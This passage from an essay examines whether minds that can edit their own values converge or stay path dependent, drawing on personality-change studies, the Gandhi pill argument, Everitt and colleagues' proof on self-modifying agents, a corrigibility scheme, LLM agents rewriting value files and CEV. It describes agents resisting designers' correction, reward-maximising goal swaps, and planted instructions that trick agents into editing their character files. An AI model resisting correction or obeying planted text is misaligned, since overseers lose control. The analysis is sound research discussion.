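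This reluctance would make endpoints depend more on starting states, much as a heavy weight on faithfulness did in the formal models. Two people who sharpened their concentration but left their sociability alone would still differ in sociability as much as before. But the reluctance may be easy to remove. When advertisements described a drug as enabling the person's fundamental self rather than enhancing it, people became more interested in changing a fundamental trait and no longer preferred to change less fundamental ones. A company selling an editing tool could therefore use its slogan to influence which traits its customers kept.

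Many students are trying to become more sociable, yet people hesitate over a pill for social comfort. Perhaps they object to the pill rather than the change. Someone who becomes outgoing by inviting people to lunch can feel that they did it themselves, and can stop halfway if they dislike the result.

People are also less keen to change their moral traits. In *Do People Want to Be More Moral?* (2020), Jessie Sun and Geoffrey Goodwin asked 800 people how much they wanted to change various traits, and 958 people who knew them well how much they wanted those people to change. Both groups wanted less change in traits such as honesty, compassion and fairness than in anxiety, sociability or productiveness, even after accounting for how much of each trait people already had. So friends and relatives don't seem to put much pressure on people to become more moral.

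Gander and Wagner also found weak interest in moral traits when people chose a trait to train. In their first study, 1,018 people each picked one from the five traits they most wanted to increase. Of these people, 16% chose self-regulation, 1% chose kindness and less than 1% chose fairness. Gander and Wagner think people may neglect moral traits because they expect them to add less to their own happiness. When they accounted for a trait's link with well-being, its moral importance no longer predicted how much people wanted to change it.

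A later study by Sun, Goodwin and others supports this explanation. According to Washington University in St. Louis' *Motivations for taking the moral high ground*, 952 people described changes that would make them morally better. PsyPost's *New study provides insights on people's motivations to be moral* (2023) reports that they were more motivated to make changes they thought would benefit themselves and, to a lesser extent, changes they thought would benefit others. People said they would like to make these changes but were not already attempting them. In a review of research on the moral self, Leach and Iyer give another reason for the weak interest. People like to think of themselves as good and consistent, and wanting to be more moral means admitting that they fall short.

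The best evidence for convergence therefore concerns traits such as sociability and diligence, which are useful to people with almost any values. Compassion and fairness are closer to values, and people are less inclined to change them, so differences in them seem more likely to last. The contrast is only partial, since people who rated themselves as less kind still tended to want to become kinder.

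### Who starts, and who keeps going

The starting state also affects whether people try to change at all. In Baranski and colleagues' survey, students prone to negative emotions were more likely to be trying (a correlation of 0.24), as were intellectually curious students (0.15). Gander and Wagner found that unhappy people also chose somewhat different goals, concentrating more than happier people on the traits they lacked. If the same holds for one person at different times, someone might work on their weaknesses if they began in a bad month and build on their strengths if they began in a good one. Both studies compared different people at a single time, so they can't confirm this.

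People's circumstances also affect which traits they choose to change. According to *Personality change through a digital-coaching intervention*, those in the smartphone trial who chose to become more extraverted were mostly single men low in sociability. They might have chosen another goal if they had met a partner the month before.

Conscientiousness poses a particular difficulty because people need some of it to acquire more. Students who began Hudson and colleagues' study with more of it tended to complete more of the weekly surveys (a correlation of 0.20). A disorganised student may want to be organised as much as anyone, take on four challenges a week, and finish none. Two people with the same goal can therefore remain very different in conscientiousness because only one can carry out the plan. A tool that edited personality directly would remove this obstacle, because the person would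 only have to decide once.

The people most likely to diverge may also be missing from these studies. Someone who is proud of their anger has no reason to join a programme for becoming calmer, and a paranoid person may not trust the people running it. Küchler and colleagues turned away applicants with marked depression or anxiety, and Gander and Wagner's first study excluded people who were depressed or in psychological treatment. Those who remained mostly wanted to be a little calmer, more diligent or more sociable, and had weeks to change their minds. We can learn much less from these studies about what someone would do if they wanted to be ruthless and could make the change in an evening.

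## Software agents that can edit their own goals

The best-known argument about software agents that can edit their own goals concludes that most of them would leave those goals alone. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom*, illustrates it with an example in which someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi knows that he would kill people after taking it, and he refuses because he judges this by his current values, not the ones the pill would give him. Similarly, a program that wanted only to make paperclips would refuse to become compassionate, because it would then make fewer paperclips.

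Gandhi and the paperclip maker are both already at an endpoint. A mind that improves itself will tend to correct a mistaken belief about gravity, because true beliefs help with almost any goal. But greater intelligence won't remove the paperclip maker's desire for paperclips, which isn't a mistake by its own standard. Yudkowsky thinks the same is true of a reasoner's initial probabilities. By default, someone who reasons by Bayes' rule wants any successor to start from the same ones. A paranoid reasoner who assumed that reassurance was a sign of danger would pass this assumption on.

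In the toy model of trust, people who followed the Gandhi argument would refuse every edit that changed their number. Someone at 0.5 would stay there, and so would someone at 0.3, regardless of the order in which they considered edits. A mood would matter only if it changed the number itself. This is path dependence in the wide sense, but the two people would stay 0.2 apart. The Gandhi argument gives a reason for differences to last, but not for small ones to grow.

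It also has exceptions. Gandhi might take the pill if a kidnapper promised to free a thousand hostages, and he might be less careful with a series of weaker pills. A goal can also refer to someone else's judgement. In a comment on Yudkowsky's article, the AI researcher Paul Christiano suggested building systems that defer to what people would endorse on reflection. Such a system would have a reason to replace its provisional settings.

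Rubi Hudson's *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes a way to turn nearly any goal into one that accepts updates from designers. Roughly, the agent picks each action by the reward it would expect if it could block updates without losing any reward. Since it already scores every action as if updates were blocked, it gains nothing by actually blocking them. It still has a reason not to edit itself, but it lets its designers do so.

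### When the power to self-edit is harmless

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that any sufficiently intelligent system would try to preserve its goals. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues worked out mathematically when this is true. At each step, their agent chooses an action and its goal for the next step. A goal is a utility function, which gives every situation a score from 0 to 1. The agent adds up the scores it expects, giving later ones less weight.

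Suppose a chess program scores an average of 0.6 per move, and each move counts 90% as much as the one before. If it keeps its goal, its expected total is 0.6/(1 − 0.9), or 6. It then finds a bug that lets it switch to a goal that scores every situation as 1. After the switch it would play carelessly and score only 0.1 per move by the old goal. Whether it switches depends on whether it scores the future by the old goal or the new one.

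| Type of agent | How it scores the future | Keep the goal | Change the goal | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By the goal it will have at the time | 6 | 10 | Changes it |
| Ignorant | By its present goal, assuming that it will go on playing as before | 6 | 6 | Either |
| Realistic | By its present goal, foreseeing that it will play differently | 6 | 1.5 | Keeps it |

The 1.5 is the sum of 0.6 for the move the agent makes while changing its goal and 0.9 for all later moves. The rewards in this example are made up, but Everitt and colleagues proved the general pattern. They conclude that an agent's ability to modify itself is harmless if and only if the agent foresees the effects of its edits and judges them by its current goal.

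"Harmless" here means harmless by the goal the agent started with. A realistic agent with a bad goal will keep it and resist designers who try to fix it. If the designers meant it to learn its goal gradually, it may stop learning early. It may also modify itself so that it no longer explores.

Only the realistic agents are sure to stay faithful to their starting goals. Hedonistic agents that began with very different goals could all adopt the same new one, a goal that any outcome satisfies. That convergence would be unattractive in the same way as that of the people who got perfect scores by deleting their unmet preferences.

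### Minds without a separate goal

The proof assumes that the agent has a utility function separate from its beliefs, and that it knows what each edit will do. People meet neither condition. In the standard theory, learning that the shop has run out of orange juice changes someone's mind about going there, but not how much they like orange juice. In the online resources for *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that people are messier than this. Someone who at first sees no reason to care about enslaved strangers can later decide that they matter, and a film or a story can permanently change a person's principles.

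People seem to be a mixture of the three agents. The curious person couldn't foresee what a year in the monastery would do to them, so they were partly ignorant. Someone who would take a pill to be content with a job they hate is partly hedonistic. Even a person who tries to be realistic has to judge by the values they have at the time, and an angry person's values may be different by morning.

The Gandhi argument rules out the influence of moods only if moods don't change the standard of judgement. If the offer came on the worst evening of Gandhi's life, he might take the pill, and the next morning he would refuse the antidote. In a mind like this, the tendency to preserve goals would make the effect of a passing mood permanent.

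### Editing the instructions or the judge

*What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?* (Koch, 2026) distinguishes four cases by what changes. In the first, the system acts without changing how it works. In the second, it changes a low-level rule, such as how strongly it associates a bell with food. In the third, it changes a rule that controls other rules, or the way it learns. In the fourth, it changes the criterion it uses to decide which changes to keep.

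Koch's example from therapy shows how easily a change of strategy can be confused with a change of criterion. A patient who stops believing that worrying protects them has changed a strategy for controlling their thoughts. They have changed their criterion only if they had used that belief to decide which other changes to accept.

Changing the criterion raises a problem that Koch calls the evaluative lock. If an agent uses its old criterion to approve the new one, the old one still determines the choice in a sense. If it uses some other criterion, we need to know what that is and where it came from. Koch found no uncontroversial example of a current AI system revising its own criterion, and doubts that anyone has clearly demonstrated a deliberate case in people either.

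The "values" that language-model agents edit are usually written instructions, which matters for experiments on these agents. Agents built with the OpenClaw software, for example, keep a description of their character in a file called SOUL.md, which they read whenever they start up. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) prevented its agents from editing this file because of a report that an agent's personality had drifted. *Autoreflection* (2026) points out that outsiders can also trick an agent into editing the file by planting instructions in text the agent reads.

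An edit to such a file can change how the agent behaves, but it doesn't change the underlying model, which the agent mostly relies on to decide whether an edit is an improvement. Everitt and colleagues' proof is about agents that can also replace the part of themselves that evaluates edits.

### Coding agents that revised their values

*Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen, 2026) tested what happens when agents with different written values can rewrite those values. Each agent ran on the language model Claude Opus 5 and spent 15 sessions improving a program. Between sessions, it kept only its code and notes.

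Four groups of agents received short statements based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of human values. Agents in the openness group were told to prefer bold changes and treat nothing as finished. Those in the conservation group were told to take small, proven steps and stop when a problem was solved. The enhancement statement was about beating records, and the transcendence statement about the good of everyone the work affected. Of the two control groups, one was told it had no values, and the other received a passage about birdsong and winter coastlines.

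In one task, the program had to draw a boundary that enclosed as many mackerel and as few sardines as possible. For each statement, ten agents had fixed values and ten could revise theirs in every session.

| Starting statement | Average score, values fixed | Average score, values revisable |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 571,927 | 557,242 |
| Transcendence | 559,474 | 548,128 |
| No values | 550,220 | 552,375 |
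| Birdsong and coastlines | 549,616 | 542,313 |
| Enhancement | 546,739 | 540,794 |
| Conservation | 511,544 | 536,851 |

When agents could revise their values, the gap between the highest and lowest group averages shrank from about 60,400 to 20,400. Only the openness group's fall and the conservation group's rise were statistically significant. Chance may explain a little of the narrowing, since the most extreme of six groups will usually be less extreme when the experiment is repeated. But the original gap was not due to chance, because every openness agent outscored every conservation agent when values were fixed.

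This is convergence in performance, and Liang and colleagues did not measure whether the values converged too. In a preliminary reading of the revised statements, they found that most had become highly specific to the task and that the statements tended to grow to several times their original length. An agent could have kept its original values but added so much advice about drawing boundaries that those values had less influence. Much of the added text may also have concerned means rather than ends, since advice that applies to one puzzle is hardly something to value for its own sake.

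Another experiment showed that scores can change while the values stay the same. The researchers rewrote the openness statement as a longer set of strict rules that expressed the same commitments. The average score fell to 559,659, almost as far as when the agents revised the statement themselves. After revision, openness still had the highest average and conservation the lowest, so the starting values still had some influence.

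With fixed values, the agents' programs grew less alike over the sessions. By the end, every openness agent was using a flexible method that could add or remove any cell of a grid, while every conservation agent had kept to a method that worked column by column. The share of a program's closest matches that came from agents with the same values rose from about 20% at first to 33% in the last session. After adjusting for program length, the share was 20% both times, so the increase may only mean that openness agents wrote longer programs. Each session built on the code from the one before, so early choices could last even though the values never changed.

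### When models reconsider what they want

*Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (Lucassen, Henry and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier test of whether models would keep their preferences when they reconsidered them. The researchers asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 to choose between pairs of cards from the game Dominion, then looked for cycles like that of the woman choosing between New York, San Francisco and Los Angeles. GPT-4 had far fewer cycles than GPT-3.5-turbo. When the researchers showed GPT-4 a cycle and asked whether it wanted to remove the cycle, it always said yes.

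Cards are a means to winning a game, so the experiment provides little evidence about values. A wish to be consistent also doesn't determine which values a mind ends up with. The woman could break her cycle by reversing any one of her three preferences, and each choice would give her a different favourite city. Lucassen and colleagues asked the models whether to remove a cycle, but not which preference to give up.

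Later work looked at values more directly. *Utility Engineering* (2025) reports that larger models were less willing to accept large changes to their future values, as the Gandhi argument predicts. These were stated preferences, and the paper adds that they don't show models actively resisting change.

Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, let six models write their own standing instructions, starting from a blank page. A model could draft a version, test it in conversation, adopt it and revise it again, or announce that it had finished. In some runs the model had no assigned goal, in some it was asked to make itself happier, and in others it was asked to make itself better. There were 54 runs, nine for each model.

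Whether a run reached an endpoint depended mostly on the model. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped in all nine of their runs, usually after a few revisions. GPT-4o stopped in only one, and Stroganov let another of its runs continue for 101 revisions, but it never announced that it had finished. Gemini 3 Pro sometimes returned to characters it had abandoned. When asked to make itself happier, it became the Weaver, then rejected the Weaver's tapestry as dead and became the Gardener, then found gardening a burden and became something else. Several of these characters came back later in the run.

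The procedure also affected whether models stopped. They stopped in 15 of 18 runs without an assigned goal, but in only 7 of 18 when asked to improve themselves. Grok-4 stopped in every run under the first two instructions and in none under the third, though a technical limit cut the runs under the third instruction short.

The models wrote down fairly similar values. Honesty, clarity and curiosity each appeared in most of every model's runs. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average overlap in value vocabulary in the final instructions was 0.59 between runs of the same model and 0.48 between different models. But the three shared values were already in the first drafts, so repeated revision did not produce them. They probably came from training, since developers train all these models to be useful assistants. Stroganov also asked five of the models about their values without any self-editing,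 and each model's final instructions were closer to its own answers than to any other model's. The starting state therefore seems to have included the values each model already had, even though the page was blank.

These results concern the wording of the instructions, which could change without affecting behaviour. Stroganov took 20 of GPT-4o's revisions and had the model compare answers written under the old and new instructions, without telling it which were which. Its preference flipped whenever the order of the answers changed, so it had no consistent preference for either version.

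The choice of baseline can also hide a change. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026), language models played people with assigned values in a simulated society. The stricter of two drift measures compared a character's first two conversations with its whole history, so a character that lost its assigned values immediately would count as stable. By that measure, only 1.9% of GPT-4o's characters and 6.4% of Gemma-4-E4B's drifted. Across the population, however, many characters with moderate values moved towards traditional values and a focus on survival.

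### From agents to people

As with the simulated reasoners, researchers can start many copies of a software agent from the same state and change one thing. Liang and colleagues' agents were all copies of one model with different instructions, so they are more like one person who receives six different letters of advice than like a curious person, an angry person and a paranoid person. If their scores moved closer together because the underlying model kept returning to its usual behavior, we would learn how one mind reacts to advice but little about whether different minds converge. Stroganov's models are more like different people, but their developers had trained them for similar work.

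An agent's written values are also much easier to inspect than a person's. Researchers can read every version of the file and restore an old one. People can often describe their goals, but they may defend answers they never gave, as the participants in Lund did.

The biggest difference between these agents and people is that editing an agent's instructions leaves its underlying model unchanged. If an agent deletes the word "mercy" from its instructions, the model, which was trained on many examples of mercy, can put the word back in the next session. A person who removed their mercy directly would have no such backup. A test closer to the human case would let agents with different starting values retrain the model that judges their edits, then compare their final values and behaviour.

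## Proposals for a procedure one could trust

People who could edit their own motivations would have to choose a procedure before anyone had run such a test. An obvious rule is to make an edit only if the present self understands its effects and approves of them. Under this rule, Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill, but the rule doesn't protect him from a series of weaker pills.

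### Steps that each seem fine

In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, the blogger Scott Alexander imagines offering Gandhi $1 million to take a pill that makes him 1% less reluctant to murder. Gandhi accepts, because he would still be a pacifist with 99% of his reluctance and could give the money to charity. He would take five such pills but no more, because below 95% he can't be sure of living by his ideals. But the Gandhi who decides about the sixth pill is already at 95%, and he is comfortable with 90%. If every Gandhi will accept a further drop of five points, the last one ends up killing people.

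Each Gandhi approved of the pills he took, yet the first Gandhi would have been horrified by the last. The slide depends on each of them ignoring what his successors will do. Suppose that every Gandhi foresees all later choices. A Gandhi at 5% would go down to 0%. A Gandhi at 6% knows this, so he stops, because one more pill would lead to a drop of six points. Gandhis at 7% to 11% can then safely go down to 6%, while a Gandhi at 12% stops for the same reason as the one at 6%. Gandhis therefore stop at multiples of six, so the original Gandhi takes four pills and stops at 96%.

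| How Gandhi decides | Where he ends | What he earns |
|---|---|---|
| He refuses every pill | 100% | $0 |
| Each Gandhi foresees all later choices | 96% | $4 million |
| The first Gandhi binds the others to his own limit | 95% | $5 million |
| Each Gandhi thinks only about his own next five pills | 0% | $100 million |

Nobody has foresight this exact. If the Gandhi at 96% wrongly believed he would stop at 95%, he would take one more pill and slide to 90%.

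A self-editor would often not know what its next edit would do. In *Saving Machines From Themselves*, Peter Suber (2002) imagines a machine that rewrites its code to become less narcissistic and more considerate, and ends up willing to use violence to get its way. Suber, a philosopher, expects both machines and people to have precise tools for changing themselves long before they understand what the changes will do. A machine that edits itself in pursuit of one desire could then find that it wants something else, and its next edit, guided by the new desire, could change what it wants again. Suber calls this desire surfing, and sees no reason why it must stop or why every desire along the way should be harmless.

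Suber doesn't think this always justifies stepping in. If the machine consented to every step and harms nobody else, he thinks outsiders have much less basis for condemning the result. Plenty of sane adults have happily become people their younger selves would have deplored. His view is reasonable, but it means we can't tell growth from drift by checking whether the machine approved each step.

Suber argues that self-editing favours whichever desire is stronger, which may not be a second-order desire such as an alcoholic's wish to stop craving drink. An alcoholic who wants to quit more than they want to drink would remove the craving, but one who wants to drink more might remove the guilt.

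### Fences, trials and vetoes

Alexander's remedy is a fence, a limit that Gandhi commits to in advance. He could swear to take only five pills, or give his most valuable possessions to a friend who will destroy them if he takes a sixth. The oath may not hold, because once Gandhi is at 95% he will want to move the fence to 90%. The friend's threat is stronger, but it works only while Gandhi cares about his possessions, and a person who can edit their motivations could stop caring. A fence that holds could also block good changes, since a zealot could use one to protect their zeal.

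A gentler remedy is to try an edit for a fixed time, after which it reverses automatically. Suber compares this to Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast before he listened to the sirens. The curious person could love solitude for a month, go back to their old tastes, and then decide. This would be especially useful against edits that leave people unable to see or repair the damage, though it would not undo any harm they did to others during the month.

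A forced return is harder to justify if the new self is competent and content. Suber likens it to "deprogramming" a Methodist who has become a Muslim, on the grounds that the Methodist would not have agreed to the conversion. The return is easier to justify if the person consented beforehand and clearly defined what would count as a botched edit, because it then carries out their own decision. But the later self may reject the consent the earlier self gave. A machine could test the edit on a copy instead, but then the original and the copy might each want to erase the other.

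We could go further and let earlier selves veto any permanent change. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) asks whether the past should have this power, and imagines showing Americans of 1800 the America of 2000. Abolitionists might have been glad that slavery was gone, but most would still have recoiled from interracial marriage, and some might have doubted abolition itself if it led to this. Their veto would have protected their prejudices along with their better convictions. Likewise, someone who deleted their mercy in anger could use a veto to stop a calmer self from restoring it. If the veto expired after a month, it would be little more than a cooling-off period.

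### Small repairs first

In a comment on Carlsmith's *On the limits of idealized values*, Paul Christiano suggests taking "little baby steps each of which ratifies the next". People would first remove whatever most obviously prevents them from thinking well, such as danger or destructive conflict, and then choose the next step once they are better placed to do so.

Gandhi's pills have the same structure, since each version of Gandhi chooses the next. Christiano's early steps are meant to improve the conditions in which a person judges, whereas the pills weaken the value Gandhi uses to judge them. The paranoid person who tries to sleep better before changing anything else is taking a step like Christiano's.

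Christiano expects the method to lose its usefulness quickly. Once people have made the obvious repairs, they have to decide which further changes are improvements, and he thinks even the early steps depend on value judgements. People have conflicting desires, and a step can strengthen some of them relative to others. For example, a tired parent who starts sleeping well might recover their ambition faster than their patience, and their ambition would then have more influence on which changes they made next.

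### Acting only where possible futures agree

Yudkowsky's essay proposes a goal for a very powerful AI acting on humanity's behalf. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. In a simple case, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in one sense Fred wants box B.

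In a harder case, Fred has decided to kill Steve and tells himself that he is protecting others. His real motive is hatred, but he believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. Yudkowsky would not count the killing as part of what Fred wants in this extended sense, because a Fred with less hatred would be horrified by it.

Predictions like this could go wrong or point in several directions, so Yudkowsky suggests three rough measures of how far to trust them.

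| Measure | What it describes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spread | How unpredictable the person's future wish is | Ines chooses the convent in some possible futures and a secular life in others |
| Muddle | How far the person's wishes conflict | Someone wouldn't want a banana if they got one, but would complain if they didn't |
| Distance | How hard it would be to explain the wish to the present person | The present person can't understand the wish at all |

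The AI would act only where many people's predicted wishes agreed strongly, with little spread or muddle, and few people strongly disagreed. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of people could outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%, so this is not a majority vote. The AI would also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. For example, if people's far-future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody now can follow, that would be a good reason to stop anyone from destroying cheesecake, but not to fill people's lives with it. Where the future depended on decisions people had not yet made, the AI would leave their options open. If people's wishes were too chaotic to predict, it would shut down safely instead of guessing.

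The same approach could help one person. Suppose Ines's possible futures are split between the convent and secular life, but in nearly all of them she regrets having broken with her sister. Under the rule, she would be advised against the break but left to choose between the convent and secular life herself. The rule would also count against irreversible edits, since these close off options that some of her future selves would want. This is a sensible response to path dependence because the possible endpoints of her reflection need to agree only on the matter at hand. But someone whose future selves disagreed about almost everything would get little help and would keep their present values by default.

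Somebody also has to write the first version of the procedure. Yudkowsky wants that version to determine which procedure people would prefer and then replace itself with that one. He allows that different reasonable first versions might all lead to much the same replacement. He also allows that they might lead to different replacements, each best by its own standard, which would make the choice of procedure path dependent too. In that case, he would accept any replacement that made the world a nice place to live.

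Yudkowsky changed his mind about the rules on agreement within two days of writing them. He worried that they would make a poor first procedure too hard to replace, because people would have to compromise on how to stop compromising. He decided to leave the rules out of the starting design unless they could be included without this effect. An individual would face the same trade-off, since a strict requirement of agreement guards against drift but is also hard to correct.

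A 2026 forum post, *Vladimir Putin’s CEV is probably not that bad*, considers what would happen if the AI extrapolated the wishes of one ruler with a bad record (CEV stands for coherent extrapolated volition). The post accepts that people might diverge radically as they reflect, but argues that rulers do many terrible things mainly to stay in power, and that most people who were free of that need and able to learn anything would want a world full of flourishing beings. Some commenters replied that plenty of people enjoy crushing others, and that this pleasure might survive reflection. One preferred human extinction to giving Putin such an AI. Another pointed out that people can reliably drop a common trait when they reflect.

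This dispute largely depends on whether cruelty is a means or an end. A ruler who is cruel only to keep power would have no reason to continue once he was safe. One who enjoys cruelty for its own sake, and has no wish to be different, might learn everything and stay cruel. Both sides argue mainly from general impressions of people, which are weak evidence about what anyone would want after such reflection.

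### Who gets to judge the procedure?

Carlsmith considers three ways to justify a procedure, one of which is to avoid appealing to anyone's attitudes. For example, one might give simplicity whatever weight in reflective equilibrium works best in physics. But physicists can check their theories against the world, whereas Carlsmith is examining the view that there are no independent facts about value to find. On that view, he sees no reason why standards that work for finding facts should also apply to values. He has the same doubt about voting rules and requirements such as empathy. Choosing among these seems arbitrary without appealing to anyone's attitudes.

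People could instead use whichever procedure they now favour. Many have no settled view about which procedure to use, and Carlsmith suggests that their answer might depend on the weather or what they had for breakfast. Watson's objection to second-order desires applies even to a settled view, which would still need some claim to authority over the person's other attitudes.

The larger problem is that the person's present view of procedures could never be mistaken. Someone who favoured locking in all their current beliefs tomorrow would be right to do so by this standard. But people do criticise their own methods. If someone's way of reflecting led them to conclude that they should give up something they cherished, they might reasonably decide that the method was at fault.

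Appealing to the procedure that people would favour if they were wiser requires a procedure for making them wiser. Carlsmith compares this to saying that the best voting system is the one people would choose by using the best voting system. Requiring only that the people who emerge from a procedure approve of it is too weak a test, because someone who brainwashed a person into caring only about paperclips could probably also make them think of the brainwashing as enlightenment.

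Stopping after a fixed amount of improvement doesn't help much. Carlsmith imagines ten copies of himself thinking for a thousand years, with ten more checking every step, and then wonders why he shouldn't use a hundred copies or a billion years.

Carlsmith concludes that people must partly choose who to become. They can treat their possible future selves as advisers and decide which to trust. A friend of his was distressed that his own idealised self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the *Harry Potter* books. Carlsmith thinks the friend could reject that self, even if every procedure the friend considered ideal led to it.

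This would free people from having to obey a procedure, but their choice would still depend on their starting state. An angry person deciding who to become may well decide in anger. Carlsmith admits that he hasn't worked out how such a choice differs from an arbitrary one, except that people who make it are not indifferent between the options. In reply to a comment, he guesses that where people's reflection leads is fairly sensitive to where it starts.

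Carlsmith takes seriously the reply that people can tolerate a good deal of vagueness. Some people are clearly bald even though nobody can say exactly how few hairs it takes. Similarly, people can act on the conclusions that nearly all their plausible endpoints share, and they can use this test to judge procedures as well as lives. For example, a group that can't agree on the best voting rule can still unanimously reject one that makes everyone lose horribly.

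The reply is convincing as a way to rule out terrible procedures, such as making permanent edits in a rage, but it helps less in choosing among decent ones. People also have to decide which procedures are plausible enough to count, and a religious zealot and a curious traveller might choose very different ones.

### When it pays to reflect first

People who don't fully trust any procedure can still ask whether to think further before they act. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) proves that under certain conditions they should think further. In one example, an arborist and a baker want the same rare orange and see only two options, to split it or to fight over it. When they think about what they want it for, they realise that the arborist cares most about the seeds and the baker about the rind. There are several ways to split an orange, and one gives the arborist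 the seeds and the baker the rind.

The theorem concerns one person who is about to choose an option that can be carried out in two ways. Suppose Ines values a religious life at 5 and a secular one at 4. She hasn't yet thought about the difference between an enclosed convent and an order that runs a school, and if she went ahead without doing so, she would be equally likely to end up in either. She thinks reflection is equally likely to show that one is worth 8 and the other 2, or that both are worth 5.

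On average, a religious life is still worth 5 to her. But if the two kinds differ, she can choose the one worth 8, so reflecting first gives her an expected value of (8 + 5)/2, or 6.5. In general, if the two versions turn out to be worth u₁ and u₂, and *q* is the probability of the first version given that she takes the option, then

E[max(u₁, u₂)] > E[*q*u₁ + (1 − *q*)u₂],

where E means the expected value before reflecting. The right-hand side is what the option is worth to her now. The inequality holds because the larger of two different numbers is always greater than a weighted average of them, as long as both have some weight.

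London and Mohseni show when to stop reflecting if reflection has a cost and each further round has a smaller expected gain than the one before. Suppose the expected gains from successive rounds are 1.5, 0.6 and 0.2, and each round costs 0.5. Ines should reflect twice, for an expected net gain of 1.1, because a third round would cost more than its expected gain.

Reflection can also help people who don't know how to weigh their values against each other. Suppose a religious life scores 8 for devotion and 3 for freedom, while a secular life scores 4 and 7. Ines's choice then depends on how she weighs the two values. If she discovers a religious community whose members live at home and keep their jobs, and it scores 9 and 8, she should prefer it whatever the weights. Two people who weighed devotion and freedom differently could then make the same choice. London and Mohseni prove only that such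 a discovery is possible under suitable conditions, so it may never happen.

The main theorem has demanding assumptions. People must not expect reflection to raise or lower their valuation of the option on average, which excludes an angry person who expects to care less about revenge tomorrow. They must also think the two versions might differ in value, and be able to choose between them once they have told them apart.

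London and Mohseni also set aside experiences that transform what a person wants. Their model describes people who work out more precisely what they already care about. It could cover an evening Ines spends comparing religious orders, but not what forty years in one of them would do to her. It also doesn't justify Gandhi's pills, which change how much he cares about not killing instead of helping him understand that value. Two people can both gain from reflection and still choose different lives, because the theorem compares each person's choice only with what that person would have chosen without reflecting.
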